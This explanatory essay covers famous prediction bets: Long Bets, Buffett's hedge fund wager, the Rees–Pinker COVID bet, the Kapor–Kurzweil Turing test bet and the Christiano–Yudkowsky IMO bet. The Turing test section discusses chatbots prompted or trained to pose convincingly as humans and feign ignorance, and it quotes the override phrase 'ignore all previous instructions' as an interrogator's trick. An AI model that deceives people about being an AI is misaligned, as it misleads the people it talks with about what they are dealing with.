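| Efros: detection without extra labels matches R-CNN | 2014 | 1 | at most about 5 |

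The side predicting faster progress lost every time. Cook was almost right, but the chess forecasts took two to four times as long as predicted to come true. The last column overstates the delay because it counts the years until someone demonstrated the result. Deep Thought was already well above Levy's level when they met, so a program could probably have beaten him sooner.

When two people who know a field reasonably well bet at even odds, their deadline should fall fairly close to the date the event actually happens, and who wins may be largely luck. Tromp's win therefore shows very little about whether he or Cook understood computer Go better. McCarthy's loss is stronger evidence that he was too optimistic, because even twice the time would not quite have been enough.

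A winner's willingness to bet again can be more informative than the win. In 1979 Levy was willing to bet on another five years, and he was right. In 1984 he was no longer willing, and he lost to a computer five years later. Tromp was unwilling to bet again right after his win, and he lost to a computer within 13 months. Treating the first result of either bet as proof that computers couldn't master the game ignored what the winner himself then expected. Five forecasts are too few to show that the side predicting faster progress usually loses, and the full record of settled bets is more mixed.

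### Will transformers still lead in 2027?

Machine-learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet about the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. A transformer processes text using attention, which lets the network draw on every earlier word when it predicts the next one. The bet's proposition, quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still have the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027.

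Forecasters have favored the transformer. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, have put its chance at 64 percent. One trader who had bet against it sold after concluding that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on better training methods. The forecasting site Metaculus has asked nearly the same question since May 2024, and its 19 forecasters have put the chance at 98 percent. Metaculus asks about "transformer models," a narrower category than "transformer-like" ones, so its figure should if anything be lower.

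The loose wording favors the transformer. Some proposed replacements are closely related to attention mathematically, and designers can also combine attention with other mechanisms in one network. If such a hybrid beat every pure transformer on January 1, Frankle and Rush could still disagree about whether it was transformer-like.

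## What does the Long Bets Foundation do, and how well has it worked?

Long Bets, the registry that Kevin Kelly co-founded, records the terms of each bet, holds the money and makes sure somebody settles it. By contrast, David Levy's chess bet rested on a handshake, and the only surviving record of the consciousness bet's terms was a journalist's cassette. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs Long Bets, which opened in 2002 as the Long Bets Foundation. Long Bets has been fairly good at keeping records and settling bets, but few people have bet there, and most of the money and publicity came from a single bet by the investor Warren Buffett.

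### Where the idea came from

Stewart Brand, a co-founder of Long Now, proposed the service in a May 2001 email, which the Long Now Foundation's *How Warren Buffett Won His Multi Million Dollar Long Bet* reprints. Two people had almost bet that day on when electric cars would become the norm. Brand suggested that Long Now could hold their money until 2016, earn interest on it for the winner, and contact them then. If they couldn't agree on who had won, they would split the money equally.

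In 1995, Kevin Kelly, then executive editor of *Wired*, interviewed Kirkpatrick Sale, who expected currency collapse, war between rich and poor and continent-wide environmental disasters by 2020. During the interview, Kelly offered to bet $1,000 that this would not happen, and Sale accepted. Kelly has written that the bet forced them both to refine their beliefs. He and Brand later started Long Bets with some money from Jeff Bezos. In *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kelly says they wanted people to take responsibility for their predictions, which is easier when the predictions are listed publicly.

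### From prediction to payout

Anyone can publish a prediction under their real name for $50. The prediction has to concern something of social or scientific importance and come due at least two years later, with no upper limit. The predictor has to explain in writing why the subject matters and why they expect to be right. The Long Now Foundation promises to keep the prediction online permanently, along with any discussion and the votes of registered users, who cannot change them later.

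A prediction becomes a bet when a challenger writes a counterargument, the predictor accepts the challenge and the two agree on a stake. Each side must put up at least $200. The minimum was $1,000 at launch, according to Finney's *Long Bets Foundation* (2002).

Both bettors pay at the start. The money is legally a donation to Long Now, so they can deduct it from their taxes immediately. Long Now invests it in a pool called the Farsight Fund, keeps half of the growth to pay for the service, and leaves the other half to build up for the winner's charity.

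If both bettors are alive at the deadline and agree on who won, their agreement settles the bet. Otherwise, Long Now decides. The rules do not allow partial wins, so Brand's equal split was dropped.

Paying in advance removes the risk that the loser will refuse to pay, as one of Levy's opponents did. The bettors have to trust Long Now instead. Long Now says it cannot legally guarantee that the winnings will reach the chosen charity, though it has a strong incentive to pay because the result is public.

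### What happened to the bets

In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, the writer Gwern counted 29 bets in February 2017, of which nine had finished, and about 207 open predictions. Only about ten of the bets were made after 2005. The stakes totaled $1,041,800, of which $1,000,000 was for the Buffett bet.

The first winner was the actor Ted Danson, who bet in 2002 that the Boston Red Sox would win the World Series before the US men's soccer team won the World Cup. The Red Sox won in 2004. People who doubted that something dramatic would happen won most of the other bets with known results. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) lists rulings that Russia's software industry had not become the world leader and that the way Americans elect presidents was largely unchanged in 2012. It also lists an exception, in which American driving fell over a five-year period for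 the first time since the Second World War.

John Horgan, the science writer who reported on the consciousness bet, won $2,000 for charity from the physicist Michio Kaku by betting that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or another unified theory of physics by 2020. Another bet was on whether the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth, and only the person who bet that it wouldn't could have collected.

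The unchallenged predictions did worse. Gwern found that more than three times as many expired predictions had been wrong as right, although people who offer even odds should be right more often than not. The Long Now Foundation's *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* reviewed nine of the predictions and found two right, one partly right, and six that had failed or looked likely to. One of the failed predictions was that people would be able to fax clothing and jewelry by 2020.

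Gwern pointed out that anyone who bet against all these predictions would have done very well. But Long Bets can only embarrass people who make bad predictions and can't make them bet, because a predictor who has paid the $50 doesn't have to accept any challenge. Jess Riedel complained about this in a 2010 comment on Econlib, after trying to challenge somebody. In 2017 Gwern offered to bet against four predictions, including the one about faxing, and only one predictor showed any interest.

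### Buffett against the hedge funds

In May 2006 Buffett offered to bet $500,000 that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a collection of hedge funds over ten years. Hedge funds are private investment funds whose managers charge high fees to try to beat the market. Nobody accepted until July 2007, when Ted Seides of the investment firm Protégé Partners wrote to Buffett. Seides thought Protégé had an 85 percent chance of winning. The firm picked five "funds of funds," which spread their clients' money over many hedge funds. The bet compared returns after all fees from the start of 2008 to the end of 2017.

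In the 2008 financial crisis, the index fund lost 37 percent and Protégé's funds lost 23.9 percent. Buffett took the lead in the fifth year, and Seides conceded in May 2017, with more than seven months to go. The Long Now Foundation's *Warren Buffett Wins Million Dollar Long Bet* gives the final returns as 7.1 percent a year for the index fund and 2.2 percent for Protégé's. The 7.1 percent seems to leave out the last year, because Gwern quotes Buffett's total gain as 85.4 percent by early 2017, which is 7.1 percent a year over the first nine of the bet's ten years.

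Seides thought Buffett had been lucky because the S&P 500 had done much better than Seides expected, and he said he would have better than even odds over the next ten years. One decade is a small sample, but fees made Protégé's task very hard whatever the market did. Carol Loomis, a *Fortune* reporter and friend of Buffett's, calculated at the start that investors would keep at most 76 percent of the hedge funds' gains and would also pay 2.5 percent of their capital each year. At those rates, the hedge funds would have had to earn roughly 12 percent a year to leave investors with 7.1 percent. The result is therefore good evidence that funds of funds charged too much, and weaker evidence that hedge fund managers can't pick investments.

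Buffett and Protégé each put $318,250 into US Treasury bonds instead of the Farsight Fund. Together, the bonds would pay $1 million at the end of the bet. Interest rates then fell, which made the bonds more valuable. According to Fortune's *Buffett pulls ahead in wager against hedge funds* (2013), they were worth almost $1 million by 2012, so the two sides sold them five years before the bet ended and bought shares in Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway.

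Hedge Fund Alpha reports that Girls Inc. of Omaha, the charity Buffett had chosen, received $2,222,279. More than half of that came from growth in the Berkshire shares, not from an index fund. If the stakes had grown as much in the Farsight Fund, Long Now would have kept about $793,000.

Gwern asked what Long Now had contributed, since Buffett had invested the money himself. According to Fortune's *The Warren Buffett hedge fund bet tightens* (2011), Long Now held the bonds, so it at least looked after the stakes in the early years. Gwern's other complaint, that the public could not check the result, is harder to answer, because Protégé never published the names of its five funds and Buffett was the one who saw their audits. Protégé's concession makes a wrong result very unlikely, but a registry meant for public accountability would ideally let outsiders see the numbers.

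### Rees, Pinker and the origin of COVID-19

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a bet with $400 at stake. Rees predicted that a single bioterrorist attack or biological accident, starting by the end of 2020, would cause a million casualties within six months. Pinker bet against it. The terms specified whose casualty figures to use, but not how to decide what had caused an outbreak.

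COVID-19 easily caused enough casualties, so the outcome depended on its origin. Pinker had won if it came from an animal, and Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Pinker explained in a letter to *The Spectator* that neither man had expected the cause to be so unclear. Pinker (2024), in *Betting men*, says they agreed early on that a laboratory origin would count as a win for Rees, and that the early scientific consensus for an animal origin was not convincing enough to settle the bet. They then put off the decision. In June 2021, six months after the deadline, the *New Statesman* published an exchange between them, Rees (2021), *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, about whether it was time to declare a winner.

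In 2022, Rees and Pinker adopted an existing question from Metaculus (2020). Rees would win if, before January 1, 2025, at least two public health agencies from a list of 11 said that COVID-19 had more likely than not come from a laboratory. Metaculus resolved the question as No, so Pinker won.

Ridley, who argues for a laboratory leak, had predicted that outcome a few weeks earlier in *Wuhan wager* and thought it would be wrong. He went through the list of agencies and found that most had taken no position and that one, Public Health England, no longer existed. Their silence counted in Pinker's favor, even though it isn't evidence about where the virus came from.

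Pinker told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted that way. But forecasters on Metaculus gave the agencies' statements only a 1 percent chance, so by the end Pinker was almost certain to win, even though he thought he probably deserved to lose. He acknowledged in his letter that winning did not resolve the scientific question.

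A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory leak was more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the US Energy Department had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, also with low confidence. Neither is a public health agency, so their views would not have helped Rees even if the CIA had announced its conclusion before the deadline.

Scientific opinion still leans toward a natural origin. In *COVID's origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had argued for a natural origin, settled a separate bet by polling people with excellent forecasting records, and reported in *Open Thread 446* in August 2026 that they still favored a natural origin too. In *Animal spillover?*, Carlson (2026) describes how the release of Anthony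 Fauci's pandemic diaries revived the argument.

Rees and Pinker's solution settled the bet without a quarrel, but Brand's original idea of splitting the money when nobody can tell who won would have reflected the evidence better.

### Should Long Now close it?

Gwern's essay began as an attempt to use Long Bets to raise money for charity. A donor who expects to win can challenge a foolish prediction and send both their own stake and their opponent's to a good cause. But the money may be locked up for years at a poor return.

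Suppose a donor could earn 7 percent a year in the stock market and then give the money away, while money in a Long Bet grows by 3 percent a year. After *t* years, each dollar kept in the market has become 1.07^*t*. A winning bet turns each dollar into 2 × 1.03^*t* for the donor's charity, and a losing one gives that charity nothing. The two options are equally good when the chance of winning is

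*p* = ½ × (1.07/1.03)^*t*.

| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed, 3% growth | Chance needed, no growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 57% |
| 5 years | 60% | 70% |
| 10 years | 73% | 98% |
| 15 years | 89% | impossible |
| 18 years | 99% | impossible |

For bets longer than about 18 years, even a donor who is certain to win would do better to invest the money and donate it later. Gwern guessed the 3 percent return because Long Now had not published the fund's returns, but Long Now keeps half of the growth, which is a large cost at any rate of return. In *Long Term Bets*, Jeff Kaufman calculated that Long Now's share amounts to a 41 percent fee on a 30-year bet, assuming 2 percent inflation and a 4 percent real return. He suggested letting a trusted friend invest the stakes and give everything to the winner's charity.

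A programmer who built the original site answered the financial criticism in a discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, another of Kaufman's posts. He pointed out that Buffett wanted a clear public test of two opposing views, not the largest possible donation, since the money was trivial next to his fortune. The bet was in the news on and off for more than ten years. This is a good defense of Buffett's bet but a weaker one of the others, because Gwern found that hardly any of them had attracted attention. Gwern also thought that Long Bets had benefited more from Buffett's fame than he had from Long Bets.

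Gwern also objected to the website's upkeep. The site had been practically unusable for several years, expired predictions were still listed as open, and Long Now had approved some predictions that nobody could ever judge, such as one about replacing linear time with "a polarity between content and context." Gwern sent Long Now a list of predictions to remove. Long Now replied that it would keep the list in mind if it ever updated the site, and that it planned to review the Farsight Fund's performance publicly at the end of 2017.

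The even-odds rule probably deters some serious bettors too. Long Now defends it by saying that "odds-making is for gamblers" and that a simple win or loss makes people write clearer terms. But MacAskill and Moll's bet on economic growth has equally clear terms at 4:1 odds, and Long Bets could not have accepted it. Gwern recommended allowing other odds, investing in a stock index fund, rejecting vague predictions and perhaps making predictors pay their minimum stake when they publish. That last change would directly address predictors who refuse to bet.

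Failing that, Gwern thought Long Now should wind Long Bets down. It could settle the bets with an obvious winner, give the remaining stakes to the charities the bettors had named, and keep the website as an archive. Long Now has kept Long Bets open and lists it among its major projects. Closing it would have meant abandoning the first bet it registered, which has $20,000 at stake on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

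## Who is likely to win the Kapor–Kurzweil bet on the Turing test?

Ray Kurzweil is the favorite to win the first Long Bet. Chatbots already pass short versions of the Turing test, but the version in the bet is much longer, and Mitch Kapor wins if no machine passes it by the end of 2029.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. The computer passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Turing left most of the practical details open, including how expert the judges should be. He predicted, as Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human*, that by 2000 a machine would fool an average interrogator 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questions.

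### The arguments in 2002

Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kurzweil, an inventor known for his technology forecasts, bet that one would. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), if Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group he co-founded. If Kurzweil wins, it will go to the Kurzweil Foundation.

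In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) noted that a judge can ask about anything in human experience. He argued that people learn mainly by living in a body, with senses and emotions, and that much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they can't put it into words and so never write it down. A computer that learned by reading a library would therefore miss it, and a smart judge could expose the gap. Kapor accepted that a machine might get a perfect score on a college entrance exam or win a quiz show, but he saw the difficulty in "what the computer does not know and cannot know." He also doubted that the brain is a kind of computer, and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been too optimistic since the 1950s.

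In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), Kurzweil called Kapor's essay a thorough statement of the classic arguments. His own case had two parts, hardware and software. He estimated the brain's processing power at 2 × 10^16 operations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations a second per connection. Because computing power was growing exponentially, he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach that level before 2020.

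Kurzweil expected the software to come from copying the brain's methods. He thought that within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record how its neurons connect. In his view, once a machine had basic language skills, it could educate itself by reading all of human literature and millions of websites. He also argued that "no set of tricks or simpler algorithms" could pass a properly designed test without intelligence at a fully human level.

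Developers built today's chatbots mostly by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without the capillary-based brain scanning that Kurzweil expected. This training resembles the reading stage of his plan, the stage Kapor had singled out as hopeless. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet even though he was mostly wrong about how a machine would come to pass the test.

### The rules

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil and Kapor, 2002) puts a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it. Those two members choose a third to represent the middle ground, and the Long Now Foundation chooses if they can't agree. If either man is unavailable, Long Now appoints a person who shares his views.

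The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges don't know, even by reputation. Each judge interviews each of the three people and the computer for two hours by text message. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, eight per judge, and a full session has at least three trials. Nobody has to tell the truth, so the computer may invent a childhood and a job.

After the interviews, the computer has to meet two conditions:

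- **The vote.** Each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. At least two of the three judges must label the computer human.
- **The ranking.** Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank, the middle one of its three, must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three people.

Suppose that in two different trials the first two judges label the computer human and the third labels it a machine. The computer passes the vote both times. The judges' rankings, in order, are as follows:

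| Candidate | Trial A ranks | Median | Trial B ranks | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Person 1 | 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 4, 4, 3 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 3 |

In trial A, the computer's median of 3 beats those of Persons 2 and 3, so it passes. In trial B, its median of 2 only ties with Person 2's, so it fails. The trials differ only in that the second judge swapped the ranks of the computer and Person 3.

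The ranking is usually harder to pass than the vote. Suppose each judge calls exactly one candidate a machine and ranks that candidate last. A computer that fails the vote is then ranked last by at least two judges, so its median rank is 1. It could pass the ranking only if two of the people also had a median of 1, and each of them would need two last places. Three judges give only three last places in total, so a computer that passes the ranking must also have passed the vote.

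Even if the judges couldn't tell the computer from a person, it would often fail. If they ranked all four candidates at random, the computer would finish in the top half 50 percent of the time. Ties count in its favor, which raises its chance of passing a trial to 9 in 16, or 56 percent.

Kurzweil and Kapor require at least three trials in a session but never say how many the computer must pass. A computer with a 56 percent chance of passing each trial would have a 92 percent chance of passing at least one out of three, a 59 percent chance of passing at least two, and an 18 percent chance of passing all three.

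The committee will presumably have to settle that. It also decides the equipment, the instructions to everyone involved, the checks against cheating and what happens if its members deadlock. Most importantly, it chooses the judges, and the rules don't specify whether they should be AI experts or ordinary people.

One definition from 2002 may also cause trouble because it bars the judges and human participants from getting help from machine intelligence, whether through a brain implant or an external computer. This seems to stop judges from running answers through AI-detection software. Read strictly, it could also exclude anyone who relies on a chatbot for work, which may be a lot of people by 2029.

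### The tests that machines have passed

In June 2014, the organizers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which helped excuse its odd English and gaps in knowledge, and it convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats. That exceeded the 30 percent in Turing's forecast, but Turing hadn't proposed that figure as a pass mark.

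Kurzweil did not try to claim the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking, posted a transcript, and expected a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed the test. He had anticipated something like this in an earlier book. In *Passing the Turing Test*, he made up a news story in which a program passes, experts celebrate and a famous critic admits defeat, then wrote that the real event would almost certainly not be reported that way.

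The evidence from newer systems is much better. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. Random guessing would identify the machine as the human half the time.

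Some models received a persona prompt, an instruction to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The others were told only that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some background such as recent news. Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention.

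| System | Chat limit | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
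| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

A machine can be more convincing than real people because interrogators can only compare a candidate with their own idea of how people and machines behave. GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than many of the humans did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the humans might have done equally well if someone had told them to play a slangy, introverted 19-year-old.

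The study also roughly tests Kapor's argument about tacit knowledge. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to spot the machine. People have written a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces, so a model trained on that writing can answer such questions easily. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or used a standard trick for disrupting chatbots, such as telling the candidate to ignore all previous instructions. These results are fairly strong evidence that a few minutes of questions about being human won't expose a good model.

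The bet's two-hour interviews might help Kapor. When the limit rose from five minutes to 15, LLaMa's success rate among online workers fell from 65 to 56 percent. The drop is consistent with this, though it could easily be due to chance. The interrogators also had to split their 15 minutes between two chats, while each judge in the bet gets two hours with every candidate. Jones and Bergen left for future work any tests with conversations of an hour or more, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers.

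*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports a much larger study, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. The tests covered conversation, image captions, word association and three visual tasks. Judges recognized AI contributions to a conversation as AI only 47 percent of the time. But in most of the tests, the judges read a finished conversation or a single answer and couldn't ask questions.

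Judges did far better when they could ask questions. Zhang and colleagues set up live chats with a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, and the judges told the two apart every time. They did not always do so against LLaMA-3-70B with its safeguards disabled. An earlier manuscript of the study, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, reports that the 28 judges in the LLaMA experiment got better at spotting the machine as the chats grew longer, and that 33 AI experts recognized AI answers in the language tests more often than other judges did. Both findings favor Kapor if the committee chooses experts as judges, though most of the AI systems tested were weak by the standards of late 2026.

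### What could still stop Kurzweil

Public chatbots normally admit to being AI when asked, which would end the test at once. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have given itself away partly by refusing unsafe questions and describing itself as an AI program. Developers choose this behavior; it is not a limit on what the models can do. Jones and Bergen point out that developers could also train a model to play a human without any prompt. Under the bet's rules, whoever calls for a session selects or provides the computer, so Kurzweil could enter a model prepared for the purpose.

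A machine can also fail by knowing too much, though Kapor had expected machines to know too little. Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's study came from interrogators who decided that a candidate was human because it didn't know something any AI should know. A model in the bet would have to pretend to be ignorant, slow and slightly inconsistent for two hours with each judge, and keep its invented life story straight. Kurzweil foresaw the difficulty of keeping up a life story in 2002, and remarked that most people can't invent a fully convincing one either.

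Somebody also has to organize the test. Kurzweil, another committee member or Long Now can call for an early session, before the final one in 2029, but whoever does so must pay for it or raise the money. Long Now doesn't have to run more than two early sessions. The rules seem to imply that it will hold the final session, but they don't specify who pays for it.

The test needn't cost much to run. Each trial takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the human participants', so three trials take 126 hours and would cost $12,600 at $100 an hour, plus equipment and administration. Funding could still be a problem. The businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual Turing test competition for decades, but it stopped after 2019 because he had died and the money was gone, according to Biever's *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (2023). Researchers have also lost interest in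 the test as a formal benchmark, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), so AI companies may have little reason to help.

The hardest dispute may be over whether passing the test would show human-level intelligence, which both men meant it to measure. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's study asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, and the most common reason for a verdict was the candidate's writing style. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness instead. If a model won with slang and typos, Kapor could fairly say it had used the kind of tricks Kurzweil had ruled out.

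Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. But so many interrogators judged by style that this argument is less convincing. The bet's two-hour interviews may seem excessively long, but they are worth keeping because they should make superficial tricks less useful.

Kapor and Kurzweil can agree to change the rules if these prove unfair, unworkable, inconsistent or at odds with Turing's aim of identifying human-level intelligence. Kapor might ask for expert judges, and Kurzweil might ask for shorter interviews. Neither can force a change on the other while both are available, but if one is unavailable, the committee can make the change.

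Kapor could also win the bet despite being wrong about much of the original dispute. He wrote in 2002 that he thought Kurzweil was smarter and more capable than any machine was going to be. A model could be far better than both men at mathematics and programming and still fail the test because it couldn't hide that ability.

### The forecasts

Forecasters have favored Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in 2025 the 525 respondents gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance. Around the same time, traders on the Manifold market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him a 60 percent chance. That market resolves in Kurzweil's favor only if Long Now announces that he has won. Metaculus users also expected a machine to pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test in about May 2029,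 which would be only a few months before the bet's deadline.

A 60 to 85 percent chance that Kurzweil wins still seems reasonable. Models have improved a lot since those forecasts, and developers have three more years. Kurzweil also gets more than one attempt, and a computer only as convincing as a person would probably pass at least one trial in any session by chance. But someone has to build a machine for a contest that few researchers care about, and a committee on which Kapor has a seat has to certify the result. Kurzweil would be wise to call a session well before the end of 2029, because a failure that December would leave no time for another attempt.

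## Who won the bets on AI and mathematics?

The people who expected faster progress won both of the best-known bets on AI and mathematics. In July 2025 two AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had thought at least twice as likely as Paul Christiano had. In August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt conceded a bet that AI would not be able to write papers good enough for a top journal by 2030. In chess, by contrast, the optimists had lost because computers took years longer than they predicted.

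### A dispute about sudden progress

Christiano and Yudkowsky both think advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about how it will arrive. Christiano expected fairly gradual change, with economic growth speeding up visibly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought the change could be much more sudden. In November 2021 they looked for something to bet on. Yudkowsky recalled in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he had named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect all of these either, and they found no clear disagreement of this kind that a bet could settle in time.

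Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students with three problems on each of two days. Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or higher. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was very unlikely, but within a week, after looking at past problems and medal cutoffs, he raised his estimate to 8 percent.

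Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. A gold medal seemed easier because it depends partly on luck. Solving four of the six problems is enough in some years, and some types of problem, such as geometry and inequalities, take people a lot of ingenuity but can be solved by mechanical calculation. Over four contests, an AI might get an easy one. To exclude such problems, Christiano defined the hardest as usually number six, or number three for certain combinations of subjects. A former silver medalist commented that the two forecasts should be even further apart, because a program that solved only geometry could already earn 14 of the 42 points in some years.

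### One bit against an eighth of a bit

If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit of "epistemic credit," enough to double his weight with observers. If none did, Christiano would gain only log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bit. The gains are unequal because both men thought gold unlikely.

Both also expected to gain very little on average. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16%, which made his expected gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit. Christiano put it at 8%, which made his 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bit. They would have needed about 20 bets like this one before either expected to gain one bit.

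One commenter thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much and suggested multiplying it by 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling to a footnote. He said that observers already had other evidence about both men, which was not independent of this result, and that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while the real question was whose model of AI progress was right. During the original exchange, Yudkowsky himself had called doubling a Metaculus forecast only a little progress, and he wanted a small portfolio of such predictions before attempting anything bolder.

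Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a "hard takeoff," a very abrupt leap in AI's power, from 30 percent to 50. But he warned that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is smooth in fields where many people are working and investing. Few people had worked on automated theorem proving, so there was hardly a trend to extrapolate, and the bet tested the original disagreement only indirectly.

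### Did the gold count?

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their experimental language models had each solved the first five problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The Olympiad's coordinators graded Google's answers, and three former medalists graded OpenAI's.

Whether this settled the bet depended on conditions the two men had never fully agreed on. They had started from the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal for a contest-winning AI. It required the developers to release the program publicly before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky disliked that requirement because a company could have the ability and keep it private, and he said he stood by his forecast of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025." Christiano preferred to require that the AI be built before the contest.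 He said he would have put the chance at 10 percent instead of 8 if developers could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

A prediction market on the bet was to resolve as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. In a long comment on that market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano set out how he would judge the result:

- The developers had to have written the software, built the computer cluster and chosen their settings before the contest.
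- The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems, like the students.
- It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. A person could translate the questions into formal language, but not in a way that made them easier.
- Only complete solutions counted, and the developers couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best.

Traders on the market had argued about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano told them that by then he would count only the 2025 contest. At one point before the results, the market probability of gold was 45 percent.

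OpenAI's announced result appeared to meet most of these conditions. The company said its model had worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or internet access, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano had also promised to give developers the benefit of the doubt if they announced a result within a week of the contest, as OpenAI did. But outsiders could not check how many parallel attempts the model had made or how it had chosen among them. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed in advance, because small changes in the format can turn a bronze medalist into a gold medalist. Google's result was officially graded, which made it stronger evidence for settling the bet.

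The market jumped to 93 percent on OpenAI's news and later resolved as yes, "with Paul confirming," according to a commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The commenter had by then lost track of what the original disagreement was about.

Yudkowsky won the bit, though he, like Christiano, had thought a gold medal unlikely and gave it a 16 percent chance. Christiano's separate forecast was correct, because neither system solved problem six. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof had solved one very hard problem, but it took more time than the students were allowed.

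### Five manageable problems and a brutal one

Shortly after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were nearly useless as a measure of new ability. The research group used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a US team coach, who rates easy problems 5 and "brutal" ones 50.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
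| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

The five solved problems were all rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had included five problems that easy. Google had already reported in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 in a similar American contest, and AlphaProof's hardest success in 2024 was rated 40. The five solutions therefore didn't show any new ability, and the sixth problem was so hard that failing it ruled out only extremely fast progress. Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability, because each system submitted one answer per problem and all five proofs were free of logical gaps.

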